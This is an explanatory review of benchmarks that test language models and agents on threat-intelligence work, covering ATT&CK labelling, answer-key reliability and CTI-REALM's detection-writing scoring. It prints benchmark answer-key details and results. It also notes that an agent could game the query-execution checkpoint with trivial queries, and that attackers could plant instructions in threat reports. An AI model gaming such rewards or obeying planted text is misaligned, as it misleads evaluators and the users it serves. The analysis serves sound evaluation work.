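The questions in CTIArena and CTIConnect are already chosen, but analysts first have to decide which articles deserve attention. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on the three stages of work at Microsoft's threat intelligence team. In triage, analysts pick out useful articles and assign each a priority. In deep search, they look for further sources on each incident. They then draft a report with indicators, ATT&CK techniques, a description of the attackers and an account of how the incident happened. Experts supplied the correct triage decisions, indicators and techniques.

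Chen and colleagues wanted measures that reflect what analysts need. ROUGE-L, a common measure for summaries, gives higher scores when words appear in the same order as in a reference text. The team compared two summaries of an article about Water Gamayun, a Russian group. The shorter one scored 0.342 and the longer one 0.306, but analysts preferred the longer one because it gave context they could use. The benchmark therefore records precision, recall, time and the amount of text processed. For descriptions of attackers and causes, drawn from 412 articles, GPT-4o rates qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5. Its judgements agreed with experts' more than 95% of the time after two rounds of adjustment on about 100 articles, though agreement on new articles could be lower.

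The team tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two OpenAI models it had trained further on security data. All four are now old, so the results are a better guide to which tasks are hard than to what current models can do.

In triage, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.36 when it worked from short descriptions. These figures imply that the experts accepted 99 of the 488 articles and that GPT-4o accepted 273, including 98 of those 99. Analysts would still have to read many useless articles, but they could skip 215 and miss only one that the experts accepted. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, calls triage performance adequate. That is reasonable for a first filter, but not for a system that makes the final selection. The survey also describes CyberThreat-Eval as the most realistic evaluation it covers, but notes that the data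 come from one organisation and that the experts' criteria are not fully public.

In deep search, GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 pages per incident with new information, and o3-mini found 3.0. The two specially trained models found fewer than 0.4. A model judge counted a page if it added any concrete detail, however minor, and nobody measured how many important pages the models missed.

Results for drafting varied widely. The indicators GPT-4o listed had a precision of 0.82, but the techniques it listed had a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.23. One model reported the identifier of a software change as the hash of a malicious file. The two look alike, and only context distinguishes them. GPT-4o's accounts of causes averaged 3.5 for accuracy, against 1.5 for its descriptions of attackers. A typical description gave only the group's name, WIRTE, and its links to Hamas, while the experts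 also wanted its history, targets and methods. Descriptions by o3-mini scored much higher, but their scores on all six criteria are within 0.001 of those of the specially trained GPT-4o. That looks like a copying error, so these figures are weak evidence that the extra training helped.

Chen and colleagues also tested the Threat Research Agent, which Microsoft's analysts use. It searches for related articles, checks indicators against VirusTotal (a database of malicious files and addresses), and uses instructions based on experts' feedback. This raised the precision of indicators by 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. (The paper's text gives 26 points, probably a misplaced decimal point, since GPT-4o's gain was 2.6.) With GPT-4o, extracting the indicators took about four times as long. For techniques, o3-mini's precision rose from 0.35 to 0.42, while its recall fell from 0.18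 to 0.16. The checks removed some wrong answers but did not help the model find techniques it had missed.

In its report on a network of hijacked MikroTik routers, the agent found that many of the routers had shipped with an administrator account and a blank password, a detail that the reviewing expert had missed after reading several articles. The agent also found that the attackers sent emails with a malicious ZIP file attached, but labeled this T1566.002, phishing with a link, instead of T1566.001, the ATT&CK number for phishing with an attachment.

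## Can models identify attack techniques, and how sound is the answer key?

Many tests of threat intelligence require the model to identify ATT&CK techniques, but the material it works from varies widely. In the simplest form, the model reads one sentence, such as "the intruder scheduled a script to run every night", and names the technique or answers that there is none. Labelling a whole report is harder because the model has to find all the behaviour scattered over many pages. CTIBench's task with descriptions of malware is a short version of this. Whether the model reads a sentence or a report, the writer has already worked out what the attacker did. A model that reads a machine's own records has to work this out itself. The records may show only that a program wrote a file to a certain folder, and the model has to decide whether this was part of the attack and what it was for. A few tests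 also cover the order of the attacker's steps.

### One answer, several scores

Suppose a report describes an intruder who ran a PowerShell script (T1059.001), used the Windows "at" command to run it again later (T1053.002) and sent stolen files out over the malware's control channel (T1041). A model answers T1059.001, T1053.005, T1041 and T1036. It has given the code for the newer Windows Task Scheduler (T1053.005) instead of the one for "at", and has added masquerading (T1036), which means disguising something malicious as legitimate.

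| How the scorer compares the lists | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole list must match | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity, full identifiers | 0.40 |
| F1, full identifiers | 0.57 |
| Jaccard similarity, parent techniques only | 0.75 |
| F1, parent techniques only | 0.86 |

With full identifiers, two of the model's four labels are right, and the two lists contain five different labels in total. If the scorer ignores the digits after the dot, T1053.005 also counts as right, and the only error left is the extra label, T1036. Which scoring is better depends on what the labels are for. An analyst looking for existing rules for "at" needs the sub-technique, but the parent technique may be enough to compare the habits of two groups.

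### Techniques from a machine's records

In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could help write the reports that most tests start from. Of the 18 practitioners they surveyed in five organisations, 10 said that matching events to techniques was difficult.

The team ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does, and got one report per sample, with up to thousands of events. They used four reports to adjust the prompts and scoring, and the other 45 to test three models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, whose weights anyone can download. Each model read every report three times, and an answer counted if it appeared in at least two runs.

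One task was to extract indicators: files, registry keys, network traces and mutexes (locks that malware often uses to avoid running twice on the same machine). The answer key had 1,472 indicators. For comparison, the team used two simple rules, one that listed everything in the sandbox report and one that listed only what the sample had created or modified. The table gives the team's counts, with recall and F1 calculated from them.

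| Method | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List everything | 1,472 | 15,019 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| List what was created or modified | 1,472 | 2,115 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 | 1,107 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 | 1,109 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 | 1,011 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

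Vasan and colleagues judged the methods by precision because organisations load shared indicators into blocklists, and a harmless file on one causes false alarms for everyone who uses the list. All three models beat both rules on precision, but the narrower rule beats all three models on F1. Its output would make a poor blocklist, though an analyst or a second program could use it as a list of candidates to check.

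The models tended to pick values that looked malicious and overlooked ordinary-looking ones, such as files in a legitimate program's folder that the malware had changed. Their low recall may overstate the practical loss, because many of the labelled indicators were nearly identical file paths from a single behaviour. The narrower rule found every labelled indicator only because the malware had created or modified all of them, so its perfect recall may partly reflect how the analysts defined an indicator.

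The other task was to name the techniques that each sandbox report showed, without a list to choose from. The answer key had 254 techniques, or 263 labels if sub-techniques are counted separately. The baseline was the public collection of Sigma rules, whose tags link them to ATT&CK.

| Method | Correct techniques | Surplus | Missed | F1, techniques | F1, sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
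| Sigma rules | 37 | 160 | 217 | 0.16 | not scored |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 227 | 161 | 27 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 102 | 53 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| GLM 5.2 | 186 | 74 | 68 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The models lost only four to six points when the sub-technique also had to match, so a model that got the parent technique right usually got the sub-technique right. Claude and GLM have almost the same F1 score but make different errors. Claude found 89% of the techniques in the key, but 41% of the techniques it listed were not in the key. GLM found 73%, and 28% of its list was not in the key. Claude's list would be the better draft for an analyst who has time to check it, and GLM's would be safer to use unchecked.

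Sigma is a weak baseline for this task. The collection had rules for 61 of the 62 different techniques in the key, but the rules are written for Windows event logs, so the team had to convert the sandbox reports to that format. Almost half of the applicable rules detect suspicious program launches and command lines, and malware that calls the operating system directly leaves few of those. People write Sigma rules to raise alarms, and an alarm on one step of an attack is enough to start an investigation. Sigma tags can include sub-techniques, as the tag for T1053.002 does, but the team did not score Sigma on sub-techniques because, they write, the rules do not identify them.

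All three models missed ten techniques in some reports where the answer key listed them, and named the same ten in others where it did not. They also missed masquerading, which the key lists for 21 of the 45 reports. Vasan and colleagues conclude that the models know the techniques but misjudge whether the evidence supports them. The same pattern could also appear if the analysts and the models applied different labeling conventions. For instance, the analysts may have counted any malicious file with an ordinary name as masquerading, while the models applied that label only when the signs of disguise were clearer.

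The team also tested whether models could prepare findings for other organisations. They added an invented victim's details to incident reports from The DFIR Report, a site that publishes detailed investigations, and told the models to remove those details. The four test reports contained 92 of them, including names and internal addresses. When told to put privacy first, Claude removed all 92 and one other value, while GPT-5.5 removed 91 and another 50 values that identified nobody. When told to keep the report useful, Claude left in 8 and GPT-5.5 left in 10. GLM left in 3 under either instruction. An organisation can run GLM on its own machines without sending the unredacted report to another company.

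In the last test, the models converted an analyst's findings into STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence. They had to link each piece of software to the techniques it was used for and to its file hashes. GPT-5.5 found all 38 correct links and added 29 wrong ones, GLM found all 38 and added 35 wrong ones, and Claude found 34 and added 14 wrong ones. Every file was readable as STIX, so a format check would have caught none of these errors.

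### Putting the steps in order

Defenders who recognise one step of an attack want to know what probably came before it and what may come next. *AttackSeqBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer this, using questions based on 408 published reports. A system built on a language model extracted the tactics, techniques and individual actions from each report and arranged them in a sequence. GPT-4o then wrote and revised questions about the sequences. The final set has 1,697 questions about tactics and 1,917 about techniques, each with four options, and 2,635 yes-or-no questions about actions.

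The team tested twelve models from 2024 or early 2025. In one condition the models saw only the question. In another they also got a summary of the report without the part that contained the answer. Three security experts answered a sample of 35 questions from each group.

| Questions about | Best model, question only | Best model, with summary | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
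| Techniques | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Actions | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

In a third condition, the models received passages from ATT&CK, but this did not produce the best score for any kind of question.

The models were strongly biased towards answering "yes" to the yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o correctly answered 95% of the questions whose answer was yes, but only 44% of those whose answer was no. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 91% and 24%. The published scores imply that the answer to about 54% of the questions is no, so a program that always answered no would score about 0.54, close to Llama's overall score of 0.55.

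Ma and colleagues also found that reasoning models often did worse than ordinary ones, but a limit on answer length may explain part of the difference. The main experiments limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, and some reasoning models probably hit that limit before reaching an answer. In a separate test, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens improved the accuracy of two reasoning models by 13% and 17%.

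The experts' scores are harder to explain. They got only about half of the tactic questions right, although they rated the same questions 4.3 out of 5 for answerability. Ma and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the questions are challenging. The sample was small, and the experts may have disagreed with the answer key, which was based on sequences that a language model had extracted. Some tactic questions may also have more than one defensible answer. For example, the technique T1574, which makes a system run the attacker's code in place of a legitimate program, belonged to three tactics at the time, so its purpose in a particular attack may be unclear.

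One question that the paper prints in full relies on a doubtful attack sequence. It concerns CosmicStrand, malware that hides in a computer's firmware, the software that runs before Windows starts. In the official sequence, CosmicStrand fetches its final component from a server, then redirects a firmware driver to its own code at start-up, and then uses a Windows interface to generate network traffic. But the malware could hardly fetch anything from a server before generating network traffic. The question asks whether the traffic comes only before the redirection, and the official answer, no, is probably still right, but the key would have been wrong for a question about the first step.

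### How far experts agree

Most other keys rely on human annotators, who also disagree about techniques. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators look for one technique in 100 sentences. Each marks five sentences, and three of these are the same. They agree on 96 sentences, but 93 of those are sentences neither marked. If each had marked five at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5% of the sentences, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095 ≈ 0.58. If one annotator's labels were the answer key for the other's, the F1 score would be 0.60. For rare labels, kappa is therefore a rough guide to the F1 score one expert would get against another.

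Published figures for agreement between annotators are mostly around 0.7. Two researchers labelled 1,965 sentences from 83 incident reports for *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026). They left out sub-techniques, which should have made agreement easier. Kappa averaged 0.68 over 114 techniques, and 49 of these did not reach the team's own quality threshold of 0.7. The annotators of the *CTI2TTP* (2026) benchmark reached 0.76. They sometimes disagreed when a sentence made the attacker's goal clear but not the method. If a report mentions only that data left the network, one annotator may choose the most likely technique, and another may choose none because the text does not support it.

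Annotators may also notice different things. In one comparison for *CTI-HAL* (2025), one annotator marked 22 passages and the other 19. Agreement on reports about the group APT29 averaged 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. For *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers judged 147 labels already in the dataset and reached a kappa of 0.67. Judging a proposed label is usually easier than finding one, and this method cannot reveal techniques missing from the dataset. A single expert labelled all of *AnnoCTR* (2024), and a second annotator labelled only nine documents to measure agreement.

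By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, and several of these papers use that word, which is generous for an answer key. If two experts would score about 0.7 against each other, a model that scores 0.72 may be close to the limit of what the key can measure. Vasan and colleagues' models score in that range, but on different material. Two analysts labeled that material independently and settled disagreements by discussion, which should give a better key than one person's labels. The paper does not report how often the analysts disagreed at first, so it is unclear how much better than the models a third analyst would have done.

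If the answer key omits a technique, a model that correctly names it is marked wrong. Claude named 161 techniques that were not in Vasan and colleagues' key. If 40 of these, about a quarter, were correct but overlooked by the analysts, Claude's true F1 score would be 0.78 instead of 0.71. Nobody has published a check of this key for missing techniques, but an older key was incomplete. *ThreatPilot* (2024) aimed to reuse a public set of 16 reports, but eight had no technique labels. Two experienced staff members revised the labels of the other eight and searched all 16 for further techniques.

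### When the catalogue changes

Another reason *ThreatPilot* revised the labels is that MITRE had modified 81.5% of its techniques after 2022. Outdated labels are an old problem, since MITRE releases a new version of ATT&CK about twice a year. To compare its tool with an earlier one, *AttacKG* (2021) had to translate the earlier tool's techniques into the then-current version.

MITRE made this harder in April 2026 when it split Defense Evasion into Stealth, for hiding from defenders, and Defense Impairment, for disabling or damaging their tools. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's security software, lists the changes to the identifiers. Stealth took over Defense Evasion's old number, TA0005, and Defense Impairment got a new one, TA0112. MITRE merged the technique T1562, impairing defences, and two of its sub-techniques into T1685, and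 gave the remaining sub-techniques new numbers. Many labels changed even though, as D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out, attackers did not change their behaviour on the day of the release.

A script can replace T1562.001 with T1685, its only successor, but it cannot always convert Defense Evasion, because the right choice depends on whether the attacker was hiding or attacking the defences, and some techniques moved to other tactics. TA0005 may also appear in both an old key and a new answer with different meanings, and a scorer that compares only identifiers will count them as a match. Defense Evasion was among the three most common tactics in AttackSeqBench, so splitting it affects many of the benchmark's questions.

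Even a correct translation from the old numbering to the new can change a score. T1562.001 was for disabling a security tool, and T1562.006 was for blocking the events it would report. A model that confused the two was wrong under exact scoring, but both are now T1685, so the same answer becomes right. A score can also fall when only parent techniques have to match. Disabling a security tool and disabling a firewall used to have the same parent, T1562, so a model that confused them got full credit. They are now under T1685 and T1686, so the same answer gets no credit.

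In October 2025, MITRE also retired the catalogue's data sources and replaced the short detection notes on each technique with detection strategies and analytics. Each strategy belongs to one technique and usually points to one to three analytics, one for each supported platform. Each analytic names specific logs, such as those of auditd, a Linux tool that records system activity. According to MITRE, the part of the catalogue for company networks has 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics in the October 2026 release. Software can still read the old data sources, but MITRE's *Detections, Data Sources, and STIX* says that version 4.0.0 of the catalogue's data format will remove them. MITRE has kept the smaller categories that used to belong to the data sources, such as "Process Creation".

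A benchmark that tests models on ATT&CK's own data sources therefore relies on a part of the catalogue that MITRE is phasing out. The change does not affect benchmarks that test them on real log tables, as CTI-REALM does with DeviceProcessEvents.

New techniques also create mismatches between models and answer keys. MITRE created the entry for T1685, *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), on 14 April 2026, so a model whose training data ends earlier cannot have learned the number from that data. Vasan and colleagues point out that testers can put the current catalogue in a language model's prompt, whereas a classifier trained on fixed labels must be trained on new ones. Including the catalogue helps only if the answer key uses the same version. The sentence labels published in June 2026 follow version 17.1, which MITRE's *Version History* lists as current only until 27 October 2025. A model that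 used the newest catalogue to label those sentences would lose points for some correct answers.

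## How does a benchmark test an agent that writes detections?

A correct technique label helps catch an attacker only once somebody turns it into a query that works on real logs. CTI-REALM, the Microsoft benchmark behind the `at` example, tests whether an agent can do this. The agent receives a short description of the behaviour to detect, then has to find a relevant threat report, choose the right logs and submit a KQL query and a Sigma rule. This work is harder to mark than a list of techniques because there are many ways to write a good query, and the testers must decide beforehand which events it should find.

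### Re-enacting the attacks

Sublime Security's *More than plausible nonsense* explains that testers often cannot calculate recall on a company's live logs because nobody knows how many malicious events the logs contain. Sublime, an email security company with its own rule-writing agent, measures how much more of a known attack campaign it catches when it adds a new rule to its existing ones. Chakraborty and colleagues carried out the attacks themselves, so they knew what there was to find.

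Chakraborty and colleagues worked from 37 public reports and detection references by Microsoft, Datadog, Palo Alto Networks and Splunk. This list of publishers is probably incomplete, because the `at` run also turned up a report by Elastic. They picked reports whose attacks they could re-enact faithfully and whose traces were good enough to write a rule on. That choice is hard to avoid in a benchmark of this kind, but it excludes attacks that leave few traces in the available logs, so the benchmark cannot test whether an agent would notice that no useful rule is possible.

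The team re-enacted the attacks on Linux machines, in Microsoft's Azure cloud and on Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), which manages applications that run in isolated packages called containers. Some re-enactments adapt scripts from Atomic Red Team, a free library of small tests that each cover one ATT&CK technique. Microsoft's standard monitoring tools recorded the attacks along with harmless background activity in 12 tables.

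| Kind of activity | Tables |
|---|---|
| Programs and files on Linux machines | DeviceProcessEvents, DeviceFileEvents |
| Kubernetes | AKSAudit, AKSAuditAdmin |
| Azure operations | AzureActivity, AzureDiagnostics |
| Accounts and sign-ins | SigninLogs, AuditLogs, AADServicePrincipalSignInLogs |
| Applications and storage | OfficeActivity, MicrosoftGraphActivityLogs, StorageBlobLogs |

Each table covers one to three days. The team removed personal data from the logs. Partly to guard against contamination, it also removed details such as the names of resource groups, which Azure customers use to organise their systems. It then loaded the logs into a container with the reports, the ATT&CK catalogue, a collection of Sigma rules and a program that runs KQL queries. The agent works inside this container and cannot change the logs or reach the internet.

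The full set has 50 tasks: 25 on Linux, 17 on AKS and 8 in the cloud. A subset of 25 tasks (12 Linux, 9 AKS and 4 cloud) makes repeated runs cheaper. An easy task covers a single action, such as scheduling a job with `at`, and a medium one covers several steps. A hard task requires the agent to connect events from different logs. All eight cloud tasks are hard, so comparing results across platforms also compares levels of difficulty. There are more tasks than source reports, so some tasks probably share a report, and an agent that misreads a shared report may fail every task based on it.

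### Tools and limits

According to the paper, the agent has eight tools. Two list and open threat reports, and two list the tables and show their columns. The other four run a KQL query, look up ATT&CK techniques, search the Sigma rules and submit the answer. The published `at` run also contains calls to other tools, including one that shows sample rows from a table and one that checks the format of the final answer. The public version adds a command line and Python, but neither can connect to the log database.

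An agent may use at most 70 messages per task. Tool results apparently count as messages, since Claude's `at` run took 11 steps but 36 messages. An agent that calls several tools at once can therefore do more within the limit.

The agent receives short instructions to find a relevant report, explain why it is relevant and create the two rules. The instructions do not explain how the scoring works. The final answer must be in JSON, a structured text format, and contain the Sigma rule, the KQL query and the rows the query returned. Since June 2026, an answer that the software cannot read gets zero on every part of the score, even if the agent chose the right report and table. Chakraborty and colleagues describe this change as a bug fix because the earlier version returned an invalid value in such cases.

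The benchmark joined the UK government's open collection of tests on 27 March 2026. In June, the maintainers changed it so that all tasks share one log database, which cut the running time from hours to minutes. To check that the change had not affected the scores, they ran two models three times on the new version and on a version from April. GPT-5 averaged 0.549 on the new version and 0.565 on the older one, and GPT-5-Mini averaged 0.402 and 0.396.

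The public version also has two variants of the 25-task set. One removes the tools for reading threat reports, so the agent automatically loses the points for report analysis. The other adds three files of expert advice on the order of work, the tools and common query patterns.

### How the points add up

The total score, R, is a weighted sum of five checkpoint scores, each from 0 to 1:

R = 0.125 × C0 + 0.075 × C1 + 0.10 × C2 + 0.05 × C3 + 0.65 × C4

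| Checkpoint | Weight | How the scorer marks it |
|---|---|---|
| C0, report analysis | 0.125 | A model judge rates the choice of report and the explanation |
| C1, technique mapping | 0.075 | Jaccard similarity with the techniques in the key |
| C2, data sources | 0.10 | Jaccard similarity with the tables in the key |
| C3, query execution | 0.05 | 1 if the agent ran at least two successful queries, otherwise 0 |
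| C4, detection quality | 0.65 | F1 score for the KQL query, and a model judge's mark for the Sigma rule |

The paper does not state how C4 combines its two parts, but the `at` run gives a good indication. On a scale on which the whole task is worth 10 points, the run got 2.65 of the 6.5 points for detection quality, with an F1 score of 0.35 and a Sigma mark of 0.61. A split of 5 points for the query and 1.5 for the Sigma rule fits these figures:

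5 × 0.35 + 1.5 × 0.61 ≈ 2.67

Rounding can account for the remaining difference. If this split is right, the query determines half of the total score and the Sigma rule 15%. The model judge's scores, including those for report analysis, then make up 27.5% of the total.

The answer key for each task is a short record. Chakraborty and colleagues print one in full, for T1115, the theft of clipboard data, which may include a recently copied password.

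| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Technique | T1115 |
| Table | DeviceProcessEvents |
| Name of the program | wl-paste, xclip or xsel |
| Name of the program that started it | bash, sh or dash |

The first group of programs can read the clipboard on Linux, and the second group are shells. A row that the agent's query returns counts as correct if both names match.

Suppose an agent takes on this task. It opens a report on clipboard theft and explains its choice well, so the judge awards 0.8. It names T1115 but also T1059, the use of a command shell, which lowers its Jaccard similarity for techniques to 0.5. Its score for data sources is halved because it inspects the file table before settling on the process table. It runs three queries without an error and gets full marks for query execution.

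The agent's final query searches for xclip and xsel but not wl-paste, and it doesn't check which program started them. Of the ten rows it returns, eight match the key because a shell started the program. In the other two, a desktop application did. The query misses another eight matching rows in the logs, all for wl-paste. Precision is therefore 0.8 and recall is 0.5, for an F1 score of 0.62. The judge gives the Sigma rule 1.0 for syntax and 0.6 for specificity, so the rule's mark is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. Weighting the F1 score and the rule's mark 5 to 1.5 gives a detection quality score of 0.63.

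| Checkpoint | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report analysis | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| Technique mapping | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| Data sources | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Query execution | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| Detection quality | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.413 |
| Total | | | 0.65 |

This calculation counts the eight rows that the query missed. The paper describes precision, recall and F1 as calculations "across all returned rows", which doesn't make clear whether the scorer also counts missed rows. If the scorer counted only returned rows, any query with at least one correct row would have a recall of 1. The invented agent's F1 score would rise to 0.89 and its total to 0.79, although it had overlooked one of the three programs.

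The `at` run suggests that the scorer does count missed rows. Claude's final query returned ten rows, and its reported F1 score was 0.35. If recall were fixed at 1, two correct rows would give 0.33 and three would give 0.46, so a score of 0.35 would be impossible. The query could score 0.35 if it missed some rows, for example if it found 4 of the 13 correct rows.

The printed scores for that run contain an error. The five parts add up to 6.02 points, but the stated total is 5.52. The difference is the half point listed as earned for query execution. The error is probably confined to this example, because the average scores in the paper's main results include query execution.

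It is also unclear where the scorer gets the agent's techniques, since the final answer has no field for them. Claude got full marks even though its Sigma rule for `at` was tagged only T1053.002 and the key lists T1053. The scorer may ignore the digits after the dot, or it may use the techniques the agent looked up during the run. The second possibility fits the team's explanation that this score rose when agents had no threat reports because they searched ATT&CK more often.

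### The model judge

GPT-5-Mini scores both the report analysis and the Sigma rule. According to the paper, security researchers reviewed a sample of these scores and found them consistent with expert assessment. The details that Chakraborty and colleagues give in the benchmark's documentation are less reassuring for report analysis. The comparison covers 20 tasks (10 on Linux, 7 on AKS and 3 in the cloud) from a single run by OpenAI's o3.

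| | Report analysis | Sigma rule |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average mark | 0.593 | 0.672 |
| Human average mark | 0.698 | 0.673 |
| Average error per task | 0.145 | 0.073 |
| Correlation with human marks | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge's marks rose and fell exactly with the human marks, and 0 would mean no such relation. With only 20 tasks, both correlations are uncertain. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.05 to 0.76 for report analysis and 0.69 to 0.95 for Sigma rules. The judge is therefore fairly good at telling better Sigma rules from worse ones, at least as assessed by a person who also reads the rule. How well it ranks report analyses is much less certain.

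This may be because the printed answer key does not name a correct report. The judge has to assess whether the agent's search terms and chosen report suit the task, and whether the agent explained the connection. The judge's instructions reserve the top mark for "outstanding reasoning" that refers to ATT&CK techniques. An agent that opens the best report but says little about it can therefore score lower than one that opens an adequate report and explains the choice well.

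The team argues that the judge's strictness hardly matters, because an average shortfall of 0.105 changes the total by only about 0.013 after weighting. If the judge is equally strict with every model, the ranking stays the same. But the 20 answers all came from o3, so they cannot be used to check whether the judge is stricter with some models than with others, such as those that write brief explanations. The two highest-scoring models in the paper are also only 0.013 apart, so uneven strictness could reverse the order of models with close scores, though it could not explain the larger gaps in the table.

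### Why score the steps at all?

The first four checkpoints make up 35% of the total. Chakraborty and colleagues included them to show where an agent fails and to provide rewards for training.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and adjusts itself according to the rewards it receives. The team describes each task in these terms, as a Markov decision process. The state is what the agent has found out, the actions are its tool calls, and the checkpoints supply the rewards. If only the final rule earned a reward, a model that cannot yet write a working query would nearly always get zero and learn little. Rewards for the earlier steps of finding the right report and table give it something to learn from.

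But training also strengthens whatever habits earn points, and some of these checkpoints measure useful work only roughly. Any two successful queries earn the points for query execution, regardless of what they retrieve. If a query counts as successful whenever it runs without an error, an agent could earn these points by fetching a single row from any table twice. An agent that wrote a correct query on its first attempt and submitted it would earn nothing for this step. The requirement seems easy to meet, but GPT-4.1 met it in only 2% of tasks, so either that model rarely ran more than one query or "successful" has a stricter meaning than the paper's description suggests.

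The data-source score has the opposite problem, because it penalises an agent for looking at a table it turns out not to need. A model trained on these rewards might learn to avoid unfamiliar tables, which is a bad habit for an analyst. The weights limit the harm, since query execution is worth only 0.05 and data sources 0.10, so developers who train on the rewards gain more from improving the final query.

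### Patterns in place of labelled events

Half of the total score probably depends on how well the agent's query matches the patterns in the answer key. Patterns take much less work than labelling every row that belonged to an attack, and a program can use them to score any query in seconds. However, they are only a substitute for knowing which events were malicious.

In the clipboard task, the background activity might include a harmless script that uses xclip from a shell. Its row would match both patterns, so a query that returned it would get credit for a false alarm, and a more careful query that excluded it would lose recall. If the attack also read the clipboard through a Python script, a query that found that row would lose precision. The scorer also needs the relevant columns, so it could not match any rows in a summary that counted suspicious events per machine but left out the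 program names, even though an analyst might prefer such a summary.

The key for the `at` task shows how easily patterns can go wrong. According to the paper's summary, a row matches if the program is `at` and the command line contains a pipe into `at`. Very few rows should meet both conditions, because the shell sets up the pipe before it starts `at`. Claude's F1 score was above zero, so some rows did match, and the actual patterns are presumably looser than the summary. If they are not, a query gains points for finding odd cases and loses points for finding ordinary ones.

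Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM Transparency Document* describes each entry as a threat report paired with a correct detection rule, whereas the record in the paper contains patterns and no rule. According to the document, security researchers and detection engineers checked that the reports and rules were sound. Their review is a useful safeguard, but to find the problem with `at` they would have had to run the patterns over the logs and look at the rows.

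Matching rows one at a time is an even rougher measure for the hard tasks. One such task involves Entra ID, Microsoft's system for managing accounts. Its administrators can create a restricted unit whose members can be changed only by people with a role assigned for that unit. Datadog Security Labs' *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) describes how attackers can abuse these units to keep their access. The agent has to detect somebody creating a restricted unit and then adding an account to it.

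Each of these actions may be routine on its own, so a good rule would connect the two. The paper does not print the key for this task. If the scorer checks each returned row separately, as it does in the clipboard example, a query that listed every new unit and every new member could score as well as one that linked them. The unlinked query might even score better, because joining two events into one row may drop or rename a column that the patterns need. The F1 score may therefore not measure whether a query connects the events, which is the hard part of the task.

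The benchmark also scores the query on the same logs the agent used to develop it, so the agent can fit the query to the particular commands in this one re-enactment.

### Public answers and a single vendor

In the restricted-unit task, a model may be able to recall much of the answer if it learned related published material in training. The research from 2024 describes very similar behaviour, and Datadog is one of the benchmark's four listed publishers. Datadog's rule *Azure user added to restricted management administrative unit* covers the second half of the sequence, and a query on the sharing site KQL Search covers both halves. The agent can also search existing Sigma rules during the task, and in the `at` run Claude found one for exactly the behaviour it had to detect.

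An agent that adapts other people's rules is not cheating, since analysts do this all the time. The benchmark tests whether the agent can make a known idea work on a particular set of logs. That skill is useful, but a high score is weaker evidence that the agent can detect a new kind of attack for which nobody has published a rule. The answer keys are a more serious problem. They are in a public dataset so that anyone can run the benchmark. An agent cannot download them during a task, but developers may accidentally train later models on them.

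Chakraborty and colleagues name two limits, the first of which is scale. The benchmark does not test whether a query runs efficiently on a large company's volume of logs, or whether an agent can spot behaviour that is unusual only compared with many weeks of normal activity. An agent can hardly learn what is normal from one to three days of logs. A query that returns two false alarms in this sample might return thousands in a large company, and the F1 score would not reflect that.

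Inspect Evals warns users that the team tested the benchmark only in English and made no systematic effort to protect systems that use it from hostile input. Such protection matters because threat reports come from outside the organisation, and an attacker could plant instructions for an agent in one. The document also warns that a generated rule may have valid syntax and still be wrong, and advises users to have an expert review every rule before deploying it.

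The paper's other limit is that its logs and query language are Microsoft's. Results may not carry over to Amazon's or Google's cloud, where the tables have different names and columns, or to products with other query languages. An analyst could take the Sigma rule to another product more easily than any other part of the answer, but the rule probably counts for only 15% of the score, and the scorer never runs it.

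## What has CTI-REALM shown about agents?

In March 2026, the best agent on CTI-REALM earned a little under two-thirds of the available points. Chakraborty and colleagues tested 16 configurations of Anthropic and OpenAI models. Nine of these were GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Each configuration attempted the 50 tasks once, using the same ReAct loop and tools.

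| Configuration | Total | Report analysis | Technique mapping | Data sources | Query execution | Detection quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.637 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5, medium | 0.572 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 0.572 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
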